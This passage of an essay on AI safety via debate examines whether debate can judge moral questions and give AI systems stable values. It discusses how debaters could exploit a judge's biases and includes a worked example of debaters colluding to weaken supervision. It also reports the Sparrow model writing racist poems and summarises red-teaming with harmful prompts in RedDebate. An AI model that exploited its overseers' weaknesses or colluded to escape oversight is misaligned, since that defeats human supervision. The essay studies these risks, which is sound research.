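The verdict might instead be a forecast of what Carol would think after reflection. In that case the debater who persuaded her was wrong, because she would eventually have changed her mind. On this reading, debate can help settle a question that has a right answer. But somebody has to specify how long the reflection lasts and what information it includes. If Carol would reach different conclusions depending on whom she spoke to first, the honest debater has no single answer to defend.

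Irving takes the third view. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he described the goal as doing what people want "even if we understood all of the consequences", a limit he said no real system will reach. The practical aim is to raise important considerations that a judge has overlooked. He also expects that "there's not going to be magic in decision making", meaning that anyone with a better answer should be able to explain why it is better. That is plausible for many practical choices, but less obvious for moral insights that people gain from experiences such as a long illness and struggle to put into words.

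### Testing debate on biased judges

Irving's main example is an experiment in which researchers sent employers pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name. The CVs with white-sounding names got significantly more replies than those with black-sounding ones. In a debate, one side could warn the judge to ignore the name and look at the applicant's experience. Irving contrasts this with amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones. If that person never thinks to ask whether the name is influencing them, the prejudice can affect every step.

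Researchers could also use this example as a test by holding debates about both CVs in a pair. They wouldn't need to know whether the applicant deserves an interview, because the two verdicts should match either way. Debate fails the test if a debater can win by using the name to make the judge afraid.

Irving and colleagues had proposed a general version of this in 2018, which was to choose a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and measure the bias after debates of one, two and three steps. Suppose judges would interview 50% of applicants with white-sounding names and 40% of the others. If this ten-point gap shrinks to four points when an opponent can object, and to one point when there is also a reply, debate is correcting the bias. If the gap widens, the debaters are exploiting the bias.

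This is a clever way to do without an answer key, but it detects only one kind of mistake. For example, judges who rejected every applicant from an unfashionable school would show no gap. The test also relies on a principle that most judges already accept, so the debaters only need to remind them of it. A harder problem is whether debate can talk people out of sincere but mistaken moral views. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reasonably believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

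Irving suggested another test for these cases. Two experts who agree on an answer toss a coin, and the loser has to argue for the opposite. Researchers then see which expert persuades the judge. On a moral question, though, this measures whether judges end up agreeing with the experts, who may share a prejudice.

The 2018 paper describes two difficulties that seem worse for moral questions than for factual ones. The first is that both debaters may accept a premise that the judge rejects. If both assume that an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's, neither has a reason to defend the assumption, and a judge who disagrees may dismiss a good argument. One suggested remedy is to tell judges to focus on what is known instead of what they believe, an instruction that has raised scores on science tests. A judge who doubts evolution can still report what biologists have found, but there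 is no comparable body of agreed moral findings.

The second difficulty is that a debate follows a single line of argument, while most moral questions involve several considerations. Irving and colleagues say that one line is enough if the considerations combine in a simple way, such as addition, but may not be enough in general. Moral considerations often don't combine so simply. For example, if the staff had freely agreed to let the employer read their messages, their consent might remove the privacy objection altogether rather than just count against it.

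### Questions that debate should leave open

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, so debate does not have to answer every question. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. It is difficult to stop debaters from pleading ignorance about everything. Developers would notice this, but they might not notice a debater who claimed to know the answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

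In the interview, Irving applied this to ethics. If people disagree too much about a question, or judge it too unreliably, the winning answer should be that nobody knows yet. He said this assumes it is safe to be slow. A driver with no brakes heading for an obstacle has to swerve left or right immediately, and he hopes humanity does not have to choose its long-term goals that urgently. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, added that delay also requires people to coordinate, because someone may go ahead with what they think best, and Irving agreed.

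Irving also said he wouldn't trust reflection if it led people to conclude that they should lock in their present values for ever. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with using reflection as the standard. If the right answer is by definition whatever people would conclude after enough thought, there are no grounds for rejecting that conclusion. He may have meant that any practical imitation of reflection could go wrong. Otherwise he was relying on some further moral standard, which debate would also have to get right.

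Another problem is whose reflection should count. If people reflect separately and developers choose one person to follow, that person's conclusions might be disastrous. If people vote on each debate instead, the group can contradict itself even when no member does. Suppose three judges think a policy is wrong only if it breaks a promise and that promise was binding. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each claim wins by two votes to one, but the judges would also vote two to one that the policy is not wrong. Irving thought some mixture of the two approaches was probably necessary but did not know what it would look like.

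### The case for optimism

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Richard Ngo (2021) explains why he came to see debate as probably the most exciting direction in AI safety research. He had originally dismissed it because human debates are not very good at finding the truth, but he now thinks that comparison is misleading. When a person makes a small slip in a debate, it is weak evidence that their case is unsound, so audiences forgive it. A better comparison is a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. The opponent would then probably catch any small error, and the error would probably be deliberate, so judges could reasonably make the debater lose for it. An honest debater would sometimes lose through bad luck, but AI systems can repeat a debate many times.

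Ngo also draws on Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that people evolved reasoning to justify themselves to others and to assess what others tell them. If so, human reasoning developed among people who were trying to win arguments, and it still became good enough for science. This makes him more hopeful that debate could find the truth even with imperfect incentives. He adds that debate only has to detect catastrophes to keep humanity safe, which should be much easier than settling every subtle question.

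People who disagree about privacy can agree that an engineered plague would be terrible, so a debate about whether a plan would cause one is mostly about facts. Ngo's suggestion for improving debate is less helpful for questions of value. He wants debaters to make predictions that experiments can check, because in his rough history of ideas, people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they began testing predictions. An experiment can show what happens to staff morale when employers read private messages, but not how much morale should count against the harm from a leak.

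### Whether moral argument has rules

In a comment on Ngo's post, Charlie Steiner objected to the comparison with Go often used to explain debate. People know the rules of Go, so they need a stronger player only to search through more possible games than they could examine themselves. Moral debate would work the same way only if people already knew the rules of good moral argument and needed help only with the search. Steiner doubts that they do. If human judgement has weaknesses, a deeper search will find the arguments that exploit them.

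Steiner argues that anyone who could train or assist judges until those weaknesses were gone would already have solved the hard part, which is bringing people's judgements into line with how they want to judge. Debate would then add only "a fancy search for high-approval actions".

The Go comparison also fails because a moral argument can change the values that the judge uses to assess the next argument, whereas placing a stone can't change the layout of the board. Sometimes a good moral argument should change the judge's values. On the view that a verdict reports the judge's opinion after the debate, this is not a problem, and Steiner's phrase is accurate. It is a problem on the other two views, because the judge can end up further from the moral truth, or from their own considered opinion, while feeling sure of having made progress.

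Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a related point under the same post. Suppose that the score a person gives an argument is the sum of its real quality and the person's error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. If they have equal variance, an argument that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance, an argument that scores 11 has an expected quality of only 1. High-scoring arguments are still better than average, but much worse than they look. In practice, Yudkowsky expects a powerful search to do more harm than this, because it will reach unfamiliar kinds of argument that people judge especially poorly.

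His example has one AI system and no opponent, so it doesn't show how much an opponent could reduce the error. Ngo agreed with the argument and gave it as one of his reasons for valuing debate. He hopes debate will let people reliably judge more complex arguments than they could alone, but accepts that it will fail at some level of AI ability. He hopes that by then it will have helped researchers find a better method, though he has no strong view on how likely that is.

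Another commenter, Rafael Harth, replied to Steiner that the objection applies only to moral questions, so developers could train debaters on physics and mathematics and eventually ask them for a provably safe way to build AI. Steiner answered that deciding what counts as safe, or "aligned", is itself a moral question. He added that even if people agreed on a definition and asked only whether a given system met it, some style of argument might still win by what they would consider cheating. Ngo was more interested in using debate to look for promising ways to train AI, because he expects that many methods would produce safe systems.

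Steiner's objection is strongest where people have no agreed standard. They do know some rules of moral argument, such as that an applicant's name shouldn't matter, and debaters can appeal to these. But it is unclear how many moral questions such rules can settle. They do not determine how to weigh a worker's privacy against a customer's safety, for example, and a search for persuasive arguments can most easily mislead people on questions like this.

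### Unfamiliar philosophical questions

Wei Dai raised similar worries in an online discussion of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Debaters may present a judge with unfamiliar situations or new types of question, and the judge may give a confused answer or need a long time to think. Dai sees philosophy as people's general method for handling unfamiliar questions, but it is slow. Its results also seem to depend on where people start, because it is hard to talk them out of a bad philosophical idea once they accept it. He cites the split between the analytic and continental traditions, and the confident disagreements that persist even within the analytic one. He hopes that humanity makes philosophical progress in the long run but doubts that the process could withstand AI systems working hard to steer it.

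Irving broadly agreed with these concerns and offered two replies. The first was that researchers could turn parts of a difficult subject into formal rules and check those rules against human judgement on familiar cases. Debates would then rely less on human judgement in unfamiliar cases. Dai responded that philosophers have no quick way to tell whether such rules are correct. Formal theories of rational choice and of ideal prediction looked good at first, but people later found serious flaws in both.

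Irving's second reply was to restrict the questions. He compared flawed philosophical theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong but works well at everyday speeds and sizes. Physicists noticed where it failed long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Likewise, debaters who can't convince a judge of a better moral theory might still be able to show that a question lies outside the range where the current one is reliable. The system would then decline to answer. This would make it less useful, because it might have the better theory but no way to use it. Irving thinks people could probably get by this way unless they need perfect answers, which they might if several AI systems were competing and one of them had the better theory.

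Dai had already pointed out the weakness in the comparison. Physicists can state the limits of Newton's theory in terms of speed and size, but nobody can formally describe the range of questions on which a philosophical theory is right. The judge would have to decide whether a question falls outside that range, and the debaters would argue about that too. Still, the judge could refuse any question that resembles a known failure, which would catch some bad questions but miss those where nobody has noticed a problem yet.

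Another participant in the discussion distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer, where people can only deliberate about what they want. This person put ethics in the second group and considered the choice of how to deliberate a separate problem from getting debate to work. That is a reasonable way to divide the research, but it means a method could pass every technical test and still leave moral questions unanswered.

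In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving treats people's answers as random draws, so asking more people reduces the noise. If 60% of people say that a scan shows a tumour and 40% say that it doesn't, more opinions help to establish which answer is more common, and that answer is probably right. But when people split the same way over whether an employer may read private messages, asking more of them measures the disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

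### Models that assign blame together

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) examines how AI models debate everyday moral dilemmas. It uses 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The posts were selected for having the most disagreement among commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed whether to blame the poster, someone else, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information. Including further runs on open-source models, the study covers more than 30,000 debates.

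This was multi-agent debate aimed at agreement, with no judge or winner. The instructions made finding the correct verdict the first priority. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

In one version, two models answered at the same time in each round and then read each other's reasons.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
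| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT seems almost never to change its verdict in this version. In the other version, the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT immediately agreed with Claude in nearly 90% of debates when Claude went first, while Claude immediately agreed with GPT in only about 40% when GPT went first. With all three models, GPT steered over 70% of the dilemmas towards clearing the poster if it spoke first and Claude spoke last, but this effect disappeared if Claude spoke second.

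Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate these tendencies. Each earlier speaker who had chosen a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose it by 9.2. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 (almost no effect) for Claude. If GPT otherwise had a 20% chance of choosing a verdict, one earlier speaker choosing it would raise that to about 70%.

The models' reasons also became more alike when they agreed. Another AI model labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy, and models that agreed on a verdict shared about three of the five. This might mean that the models had persuaded each other, or that a model which adopts a verdict also adopts the reasons given for it. The labels are also rough. When a person labelled a sample of the explanations, their labels matched the AI's only slightly more than the labels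 of two agreeing models matched each other.

The researchers ran each experiment once, on models that are now old, and nobody can say which verdicts were right. But the order effect matters whatever the right verdicts are. The order of speaking can't change a moral fact, and it shouldn't change what someone would think after careful reflection, so a verdict that changes with it reflects at best a present and fairly unsettled opinion.

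It is less clear how much of this applies to debate with a judge, where the debaters have no reason to give in to each other. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to concentrate on convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less often and reached agreement much less often. The judge could still be sensitive to order, as some of the small AI judges of science questions were. Irving and colleagues foresaw that going first might help or hurt a debater, and suggested having both sides speak simultaneously or holding each debate twice with the order reversed. Reversing the order would be particularly useful for moral questions because, like the paired CVs, it can reveal unreliable verdicts when nobody knows the right answer, although it would miss a mistake that the judge makes both times.

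### Experiments with human judges

The main experiments with human judges have used questions about short stories, physics puzzles, COVID-19, little-known science and a detective story. All these questions had factual answers that the researchers knew. The COVID-19 study came closest to ethics, because its subject was politically divisive. Carro's group studied subjective questions, but used AI models as judges.

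Irving and colleagues proposed comparing verdicts on paired CVs and measuring whether a known prejudice shrinks as a debate gets longer, but none of these experiments did either. Both tests would be fairly easy to run now that AI models can argue fluently, which they could not do in 2018.

Testing whether debate anticipates what people would think after reflection would be harder. Researchers could ask judges a moral question before a debate, straight after it, and again some months later, when they had heard more from both sides. If most judges kept their post-debate verdict, that would be encouraging, but it might only mean that people find it hard to abandon a view they have adopted, as Dai fears. The researchers would therefore need a second group who spent the same months thinking about the question without having seen the debate, to see whether both groups reached similar verdicts.

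## The argument that debate has no memory and no principles

Even if debate could settle individual moral questions well, its answers might contradict each other, because the rules don't connect one debate to the next. The argument has six steps.

1. No memory: the judge decides each debate from its own transcript, without information from earlier debates.
2. No precedent: nothing obliges the judge to make a verdict fit earlier ones, or to give a reason when it doesn't.
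3. No principles: no general statement of value limits which answers may win.
4. The verdicts in a series of debates can therefore conflict.
5. An AI system trained by debate learns its values only from the verdicts.
6. The system therefore need not acquire stable values.

A system is "stable" here if it gives compatible answers to related questions, and to the same question at different times, unless it has learned something that justifies a change.

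The first three premises describe the 2018 rules fairly, because the instruction to reward the most useful true statement leaves the judge to decide what is useful. But the rules don't forbid memory or principles. If Bob knows that the judge, Carol, ruled against reading staff messages last month, he may remind her of it. He may also appeal to a right to privacy, though Carol is free to ignore either argument.

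The conclusion is only that verdicts can conflict. The premises don't show that separate debates cannot produce consistent values. A kitchen scale keeps no record of what it weighed yesterday, but it gives the same bag of flour the same weight today. Verdicts could be just as consistent if Carol's judgements were reliable enough and compatible with one another.

Irving and colleagues did not worry about memory because it doesn't change optimal play. Suppose Alice can win a certain kind of debate 60% of the time whatever Bob does, and Bob can hold her to 60% whatever she does. Over ten debates, by treating each one separately, Alice can guarantee an average of six wins and Bob can hold her to that average. Neither can guarantee a better result by remembering earlier debates.

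This is correct, but it concerns how often each debater wins, and two contradictory verdicts can produce the same rewards as two compatible ones. The result also assumes that Carol's reactions don't depend on earlier debates. If she remembers them, Alice might do better by losing today to establish a point she can use to win two later debates.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that Carol is right 90% of the time and that her mistakes are independent. If she judges two debates on the same yes-or-no question, she contradicts herself whenever exactly one verdict is right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. To contradict herself only 1% of the time, she would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Khan's human judges, who were right in 88% of debates about hidden stories, would contradict each other on 21% of repeated questions if their mistakes were independent.

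Linked questions require a more accurate judge. Suppose ten departments of a company each ask whether they may read staff messages, and their situations are alike in every way that matters. Carol gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. She almost never gets all ten wrong, so in nearly all of the other 65% of cases, she allows some departments to read messages and forbids others. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten right, she would need to be right about 99% of the time on each question.

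The 65% is the probability of a contradiction only because the ten cases are alike. If they were less closely related, one wrong verdict might be compatible with the other nine. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. If she always sides with the employer, she never contradicts herself on these questions, however often she is wrong.

### Preferences that go in a circle

A judge can also cause trouble without making any random mistakes. Suppose that a company is choosing between three policies.

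- A: nobody reads staff messages.
- B: security officers read the messages of people they suspect.
- C: software scans everyone's messages.

Carol prefers B to A because B would stop leaks. She prefers C to B because C treats everyone alike. But she prefers A to C because A leaves people their privacy. Each preference is reasonable by itself, and each matters more to her than the 1-unit cost of a change.

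The company starts with policy A and a budget of 100 units. In the first debate, Alice proposes a switch to B, and Carol approves it. Carol then approves a switch to C in the second debate and a switch back to A in the third, which leaves the company with its original policy and 97 units. After 30 switches, it has completed the cycle ten times and has 70 units left. Philosophers call this a money pump. Nobody has lied to Carol, and every verdict matches her preferences.

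Debate is open to this problem because, for systems that act in the world, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action. If Carol saw all 30 switches as a single plan, Bob could point out that the company would end up where it began, but with 30 units less. In separate debates, he can say this only if he knows the history. Even then, Carol would learn that something was wrong but not which of her three preferences to give up.

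The debate format could also help create the circle. A debate follows a single line of argument to one deciding point, which may be leaks when the choice is between A and B, equal treatment when it is between B and C, and privacy when it is between C and A. If Carol instead scored every policy on all three considerations and added the scores, using the same weights each time, she could not prefer them in a circle.

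A circle also undermines individual debates. The holiday example assumed that one destination was better than all the others, but none of Carol's three policies beats the other two. Bob can beat whichever policy Alice proposes first, so training gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

If the debaters speak simultaneously, as Irving and colleagues suggest, Carol's preferences turn the choice of answers into a game of rock, paper, scissors. The best strategy is to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. A system that had learned this strategy perfectly would give different answers two-thirds of the time when asked the same question twice. A debater could avoid this by arguing that the question has no best answer, which judges are supposed to reward when it is justified. But a debater can make that argument only if the debate covers all three policies.

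### Whether a fixed judge can contradict herself

A defender of debate might blame Carol, the judge, for the contradictions. In the theorem that debate can answer any PSPACE question, the judge is a fixed program and the debaters play perfectly, so each yes-or-no question has the same outcome every time it is debated. Under these conditions, the 18% rate of contradiction disappears without any memory, because it came entirely from Carol reacting differently to the same question.

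This reply works for repeated questions but not for linked ones. Carol's three preferences never changed, and the company still lost 30 units. The theorem allows the judge to be any polynomial-time program, including one whose judgements about different questions conflict. To rule out conflicting verdicts, the defender must assume that Carol's basic judgements are both fixed and consistent with one another.

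Replacing Carol with a panel may make this harder, because majority votes can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose three judges rank the policies as follows.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | C | B | A |
| Dan | B | A | C |
| Erin | A | C | B |

Every member of this panel has a consistent ranking, but a majority prefers B to A (Carol and Dan), C to B (Carol and Erin), and A to C (Dan and Erin). The panel therefore has the same circular preferences that Carol had in the earlier example, and it would approve the same 30 switches, each by two votes to one.

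Sending debates to different judges can produce inconsistent verdicts even if no judge ever changes her mind. If two judges disagree on 20% of questions and each debate goes to one of them at random, a question debated twice will reach both judges half the time. The two verdicts will therefore conflict on 10% of repeated questions.

Questions of fact have an advantage here. Dario Amodei, who co-invented debate and now heads Anthropic, was once asked how language models could learn about the world from incomplete and partly inaccurate data. He answered that "all the true things are connected in the world", whereas lies don't fit with the rest. Queloz (2025) quotes this remark in an article on whether AI can rely on the same idea in questions of value.

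If every verdict on a factual question is true, the verdicts can't contradict each other, because they all describe the same world, so memory would add nothing. Values may not have this guarantee. For example, privacy and security are both worth protecting, but they can require opposite actions. Someone who believes in a single system of moral truths could still expect correct moral verdicts to be consistent. But if a verdict is a forecast of what Carol would think after reflection, correct verdicts are consistent only if her reflective opinions are.

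The premises about memory, precedent and principles are all compatible with this reply, but the argument needs a further condition. Verdicts conflict only if the judge's own judgements vary or clash, or if different judges disagree.

### What training carries over

Debaters bring something from one debate to the next, because verdicts change the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the changed model takes part in later debates. So the first premise is true of Carol but only partly true of the debaters.

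*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares training data to precedent in law, with each acting as "the guiding hand of the past". It also notes that past decisions may support several rules equally well, in which case a court has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. A trained model also extends past verdicts to new cases, but nobody has to state or defend the rule it follows. Carol also cannot ask which earlier verdicts led a debater to its answer.

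Training deals well with random mistakes. Suppose the model in effect learns the majority verdict of nine debates on each question. If Carol is right 90% of the time, that majority is wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. Two such majorities would contradict each other 0.18% of the time, compared with 18% for two single verdicts. The problem in the first worked example is therefore much smaller for a system trained on many verdicts than for anyone who acts on individual ones.

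Irving and colleagues note that a model trained directly on people's answers can improve on them only by removing "unsystematic errors". Carol's circular preferences are systematic, so a model that stands in for her could learn to favour B over A, C over B and A over C. It reads a transcript and names a winner, and nothing in that task prevents circular preferences.

Ordinary RLHF would happen to prevent this because its reward models usually give each output a single score. If B scores higher than A and C higher than B, then C must score higher than A. When Carol's three preferences are equally strong, the reward model fits them best by giving all three policies the same score. The company would then have no reason to keep switching, but the model would have discarded Carol's preferences without resolving the conflict between them.

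Further training can also erase what a model's weights store. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and then lose the ability to expose lies, so one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Keeping earlier versions of the model as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

Values could fade in a similar way if training continues on recent verdicts. As a rough illustration, if each round of training moved the model a tenth of the way towards the latest verdicts, the influence of an earlier verdict would fall to 12% of its original strength after 20 rounds. Buhl's safety case requires continued training to keep the error rate within a set limit, but that wouldn't necessarily stop the values from drifting. If Carol's current opinion is the standard of correctness, the system's values can change along with hers without the system ever making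 an error.

Training doesn't guarantee that a language model will give consistent moral answers. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested several models, including versions of GPT, Mistral and Llama, on moral scenarios and converted their answers into logical statements to look for contradictions. The models contradicted their own earlier answers, even when applying the same school of moral thought.

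A model's role can also affect its answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions where people disagree. The models were fairly neutral or nuanced when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side when they acted as judges or debaters. What a model argues in a debate may therefore be a poor guide to what it will tell a user.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving gave an older example. Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022, had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving said he is less confident than many people at AI companies that models will generalise well, and that he and Amodei had disagreed about this since their time at OpenAI.

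None of these models learned its values from debates, so we can't tell from them how a debate-trained system would behave. They still weaken the reply, because they show that a model can store a great deal in its weights and give conflicting answers anyway. Proponents of the argument have to give up the claim that nothing passes between debates. But the weights don't require Carol to respect earlier verdicts, and they don't contain a principle she could read and apply.

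### Where the values come from

Another reply is that debate was meant to check answers, and that a system's values can come from somewhere else. Researchers' descriptions of the method give this some support. Barnes and colleagues wanted non-experts to be able to reward experts for helpful answers. Buhl's safety case presents debate as a way to use one powerful system to point out flaws in another's work, and sets aside questions that involve value judgements.

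Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading AI companies all plan a similar division of labour, combining character training, which tries to make a model generally good, with scalable oversight and close monitoring. Anthropic mostly explains to its models what good behaviour is and adds a few strict rules, while OpenAI relies on more rules. If the system gets its values from this kind of training, it doesn't learn them only from verdicts, so step 5 of the argument is false.

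The reply suits these later plans better than it suits the original proposal. Irving and colleagues said AI systems need to "learn complex human goals and preferences", and proposed debate as a way to do this. The argument is a fair objection to that aim, and to Irving's hope that debate would approximate the results of long reflection.

Checking answers is also hard to separate from teaching values, because the verdicts still change the model. If character training teaches a system to respect privacy, but the system keeps winning debates by arguing for surveillance, the two kinds of training conflict. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters, the rewards soon mattered more than the written instructions. Character training may be more durable than an instruction, but that experiment didn't test this.

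If AI models act as judges, the consistency of their verdicts will depend on their own values. Irving said character training is supposed to help, because a well-behaved model would supervise its successors well. When he was asked, in effect, whether weaker models can guide stronger ones this way, he answered, "We just don't know."

Giving the judge written principles doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether a response broke one rule, and then whether it broke any rule in a larger set that included the first. In one case, an AI system had told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it considered that rule alone, but found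 no violation when it considered all of OpenAI's published rules for its models, including that one.

The judges' inconsistencies were nearly always towards leniency with the larger set, and became more common as the set grew. Liao and colleagues found that prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but that further training and clearer rules did. A lack of principles is therefore only one possible cause of conflicting verdicts, since a judge can also be given the right principle and fail to apply it.

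A defender could go further and say that an AI system doesn't need to store values at all. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) roughly defines human values as whatever makes people choose one option over another in each case, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. On this definition, values belong to people, and a system that could predict their corrected choices in each case would need no principles of its own.

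But separate debates are weak at making this correction. People often correct a moral view by comparing cases. Carol might think that an employer may read emails but not letters, and see no problem until someone asks her what the difference is. In a debate about emails, Bob will mention letters only if it helps him win. If both debaters expect Carol to dismiss the comparison, she may never hear it, leaving her two verdicts in conflict. The objection applies even if debate is used only to check answers, as long as some of those answers concern values.

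### Reasons to forget

Forgetting can also be useful, as it is in cross-examination. Irving and colleagues consider using a new pair of agents for each step of a debate. The Alice in step seven would then have no motive to defend a lie, or an honest mistake, made by the Alice in step two. But Carol would have to judge each statement separately, which may be much harder than deciding who won the whole debate.

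These are reasons to hide parts of the current transcript from a debater, but not strong reasons to hide earlier verdicts. Every copy of Alice could receive the same list of last year's verdicts without learning what the others had just said, so cross-examination would still work.

The danger of collusion is a better reason to keep debates separate. The zero-sum rule discourages collusion even between debaters who remember every previous debate. If they agreed to take turns winning, the one due to lose could always do better by breaking the agreement. But the rule may not discourage collusion if the debaters want something besides winning, such as weaker supervision.

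Suppose Alice and Bob each get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus an extra 0.1 for every debate in which they collude. If Alice is due to lose today, she could break the agreement and win instead, gaining 2 points. But if Bob remembers, he will stop cooperating, and Alice will lose 100 × 0.1 = 10 points over the next 100 debates, so she does better by keeping the agreement. If neither debater can find out what happened in earlier debates, Bob can't punish her and she has no reason to keep it.

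Debaters could collude even without remembering past debates. In self-play, they are copies of one model, and both may have learned the same convention, such as letting whoever speaks first win. Developers might notice a convention this simple, because the first speaker would win far too often, but a subtler one could be hard to find.

Separate debates also limit the damage from a wrong verdict. If Carol judges the same question ten times, with an independent 10% chance of error each time, she will be wrong once on average, and the chance that she is wrong every time is one in ten billion. If she always repeated her first verdict, she would never contradict herself, but there would be a 10% chance that all ten verdicts were wrong.

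These considerations give designers a reason to accept the argument's first premise and tolerate some conflicting verdicts in exchange for safer debaters, but they don't refute any of the premises. The case for leaving out principles is weaker, because debaters can share a written principle without learning anything about each other's past behaviour.

### Inconsistency with a reason

The argument also assumes that a system's values should be consistent. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues dispute this in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that each kind of inconsistency is sometimes justified and even desirable. They propose that language models should be "reasonably" inconsistent, treating consistency as a norm that good reasons can override.

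Some apparent conflicts between verdicts are easy to defend. Carol might rule in January that an employer may not read private messages, and in June that it may, because the second case involved a leak of patients' medical records. Or she might have heard a better argument in June and changed her mind. A rule that every verdict must match earlier ones would preserve her January opinion even if it was wrong.

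Stenseke and colleagues also criticise tests that assume moral consistency is always good. Some of the contradictions reported in *Incoherent by Design?* may be justified, although a justification is harder to find when a model contradicts itself while using the same moral theory in closely related cases.

This reply drops the assumption that any conflict between verdicts is a fault. But it makes the premise about precedent more important, because Stenseke and colleagues allow a departure only when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify it and the system makes those reasons transparent. Somebody in the June debate has to know what Carol decided in January to explain why her June verdict differs. Otherwise, the June transcript might not show whether she had a good reason for departing from her earlier verdict.

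The company's 30 policy changes fail this test. Carol could give a reason for each change, but not for the whole series, because by the end only the budget had changed.

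## Adding records and principles to debate

A judge could use a record of earlier verdicts to explain why a new verdict departs from them, and could test each verdict against a written principle. Researchers have built AI systems that use records and others that use principles, though rarely to make answers consistent. Courts have long used both together.

### Systems that remember past debates

Memory of past debates is rare even in multi-agent debate, where models work towards an answer together. Motger and colleagues found that in 94.7% of the 151 designs in their July 2026 survey, the models have access only to the current debate. Four designs keep information across debates, and three of those also store it in the models' weights through further training. The search for papers ended in July 2025, so the survey leaves out newer systems.

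*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns past debates into written lessons. Three language models respond to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, then read each other's responses and revise their own over three rounds. In the most successful version, another model also questions them. A safety classifier called LlamaGuard then labels each response safe or unsafe. If any response is unsafe, another model reads the debate and explains what went wrong. The system stores this explanation as a lesson, and in later debates shows the debaters the five lessons most relevant to the new prompt.

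With one group of three small models, 38.7% of responses to a standard set of harmful requests were unsafe when the models answered alone. Debate reduced this to 21.0%, and debate with written lessons reduced it to 15.2%. The paper's headline drops of 17.7% and 23.5% are these differences in percentage points. Debate without the lessons accounted for about three-quarters of the larger drop. Training the models on the lessons as well as showing them the text lowered the figure to 6.1%. Turning the lessons into program rules that block similar requests before the debaters see them gave the lowest figure, 3.6%.

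Principles written by people did nearly as well on this test without any debate. When each model used them to criticise and revise its own responses, 15.4% were unsafe. The lessons did much better on a second test, which hides harmful requests in ordinary conversation, with 3.1% of responses unsafe compared with 8.1% for the principles. This may be because the lessons came from the debaters' own mistakes on requests of that kind, which the principles might not have covered.

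These results show that a record of past debates can improve later ones, but Asad and colleagues measured safety and did not test whether answers to related questions agreed. All of their lessons also came from one classifier with a fixed standard. A record of moral verdicts would have no such standard, and the lessons drawn from two of its entries could contradict each other.

### When a record misleads

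Earlier information can also do harm. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that solves a mathematics problem correctly, reads another model's wrong solution, and switches to it in the next round. They call the previous round's answers "memories", although these are part of a single debate's transcript.

They assume that a model that has read N wrong answers gives the right one with probability e^(−αN), where a larger α means the model is more easily misled. If α is 0.5, the probability is 61% after one wrong answer, 37% after two and 22% after three. The formula is a simplification, since it implies that a model that has read no wrong answers is always right.

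Tian and colleagues propose having the models assess the previous answers and hide any that seem wrong. They report that this generally beats ordinary multi-agent debate. However, when Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, tested it on three other models, average accuracy fell for all of them, in one case from 57.1% with ordinary debate to 50.1%. The method depends on the models recognizing which answers are wrong, and Jin, Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding answers sometimes discards useful information.

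Jin and colleagues built a system that carries information between debates. It stores each question, the models' answers, how far they agreed, and which of them were right. When the models in a new debate mostly agree, the system retrieves a more varied set of past cases, in case the majority is wrong. When they are divided, it favours similar cases that ended well. It also uses the record to estimate how reliable each model has been in similar situations, and labels that model's answers accordingly.

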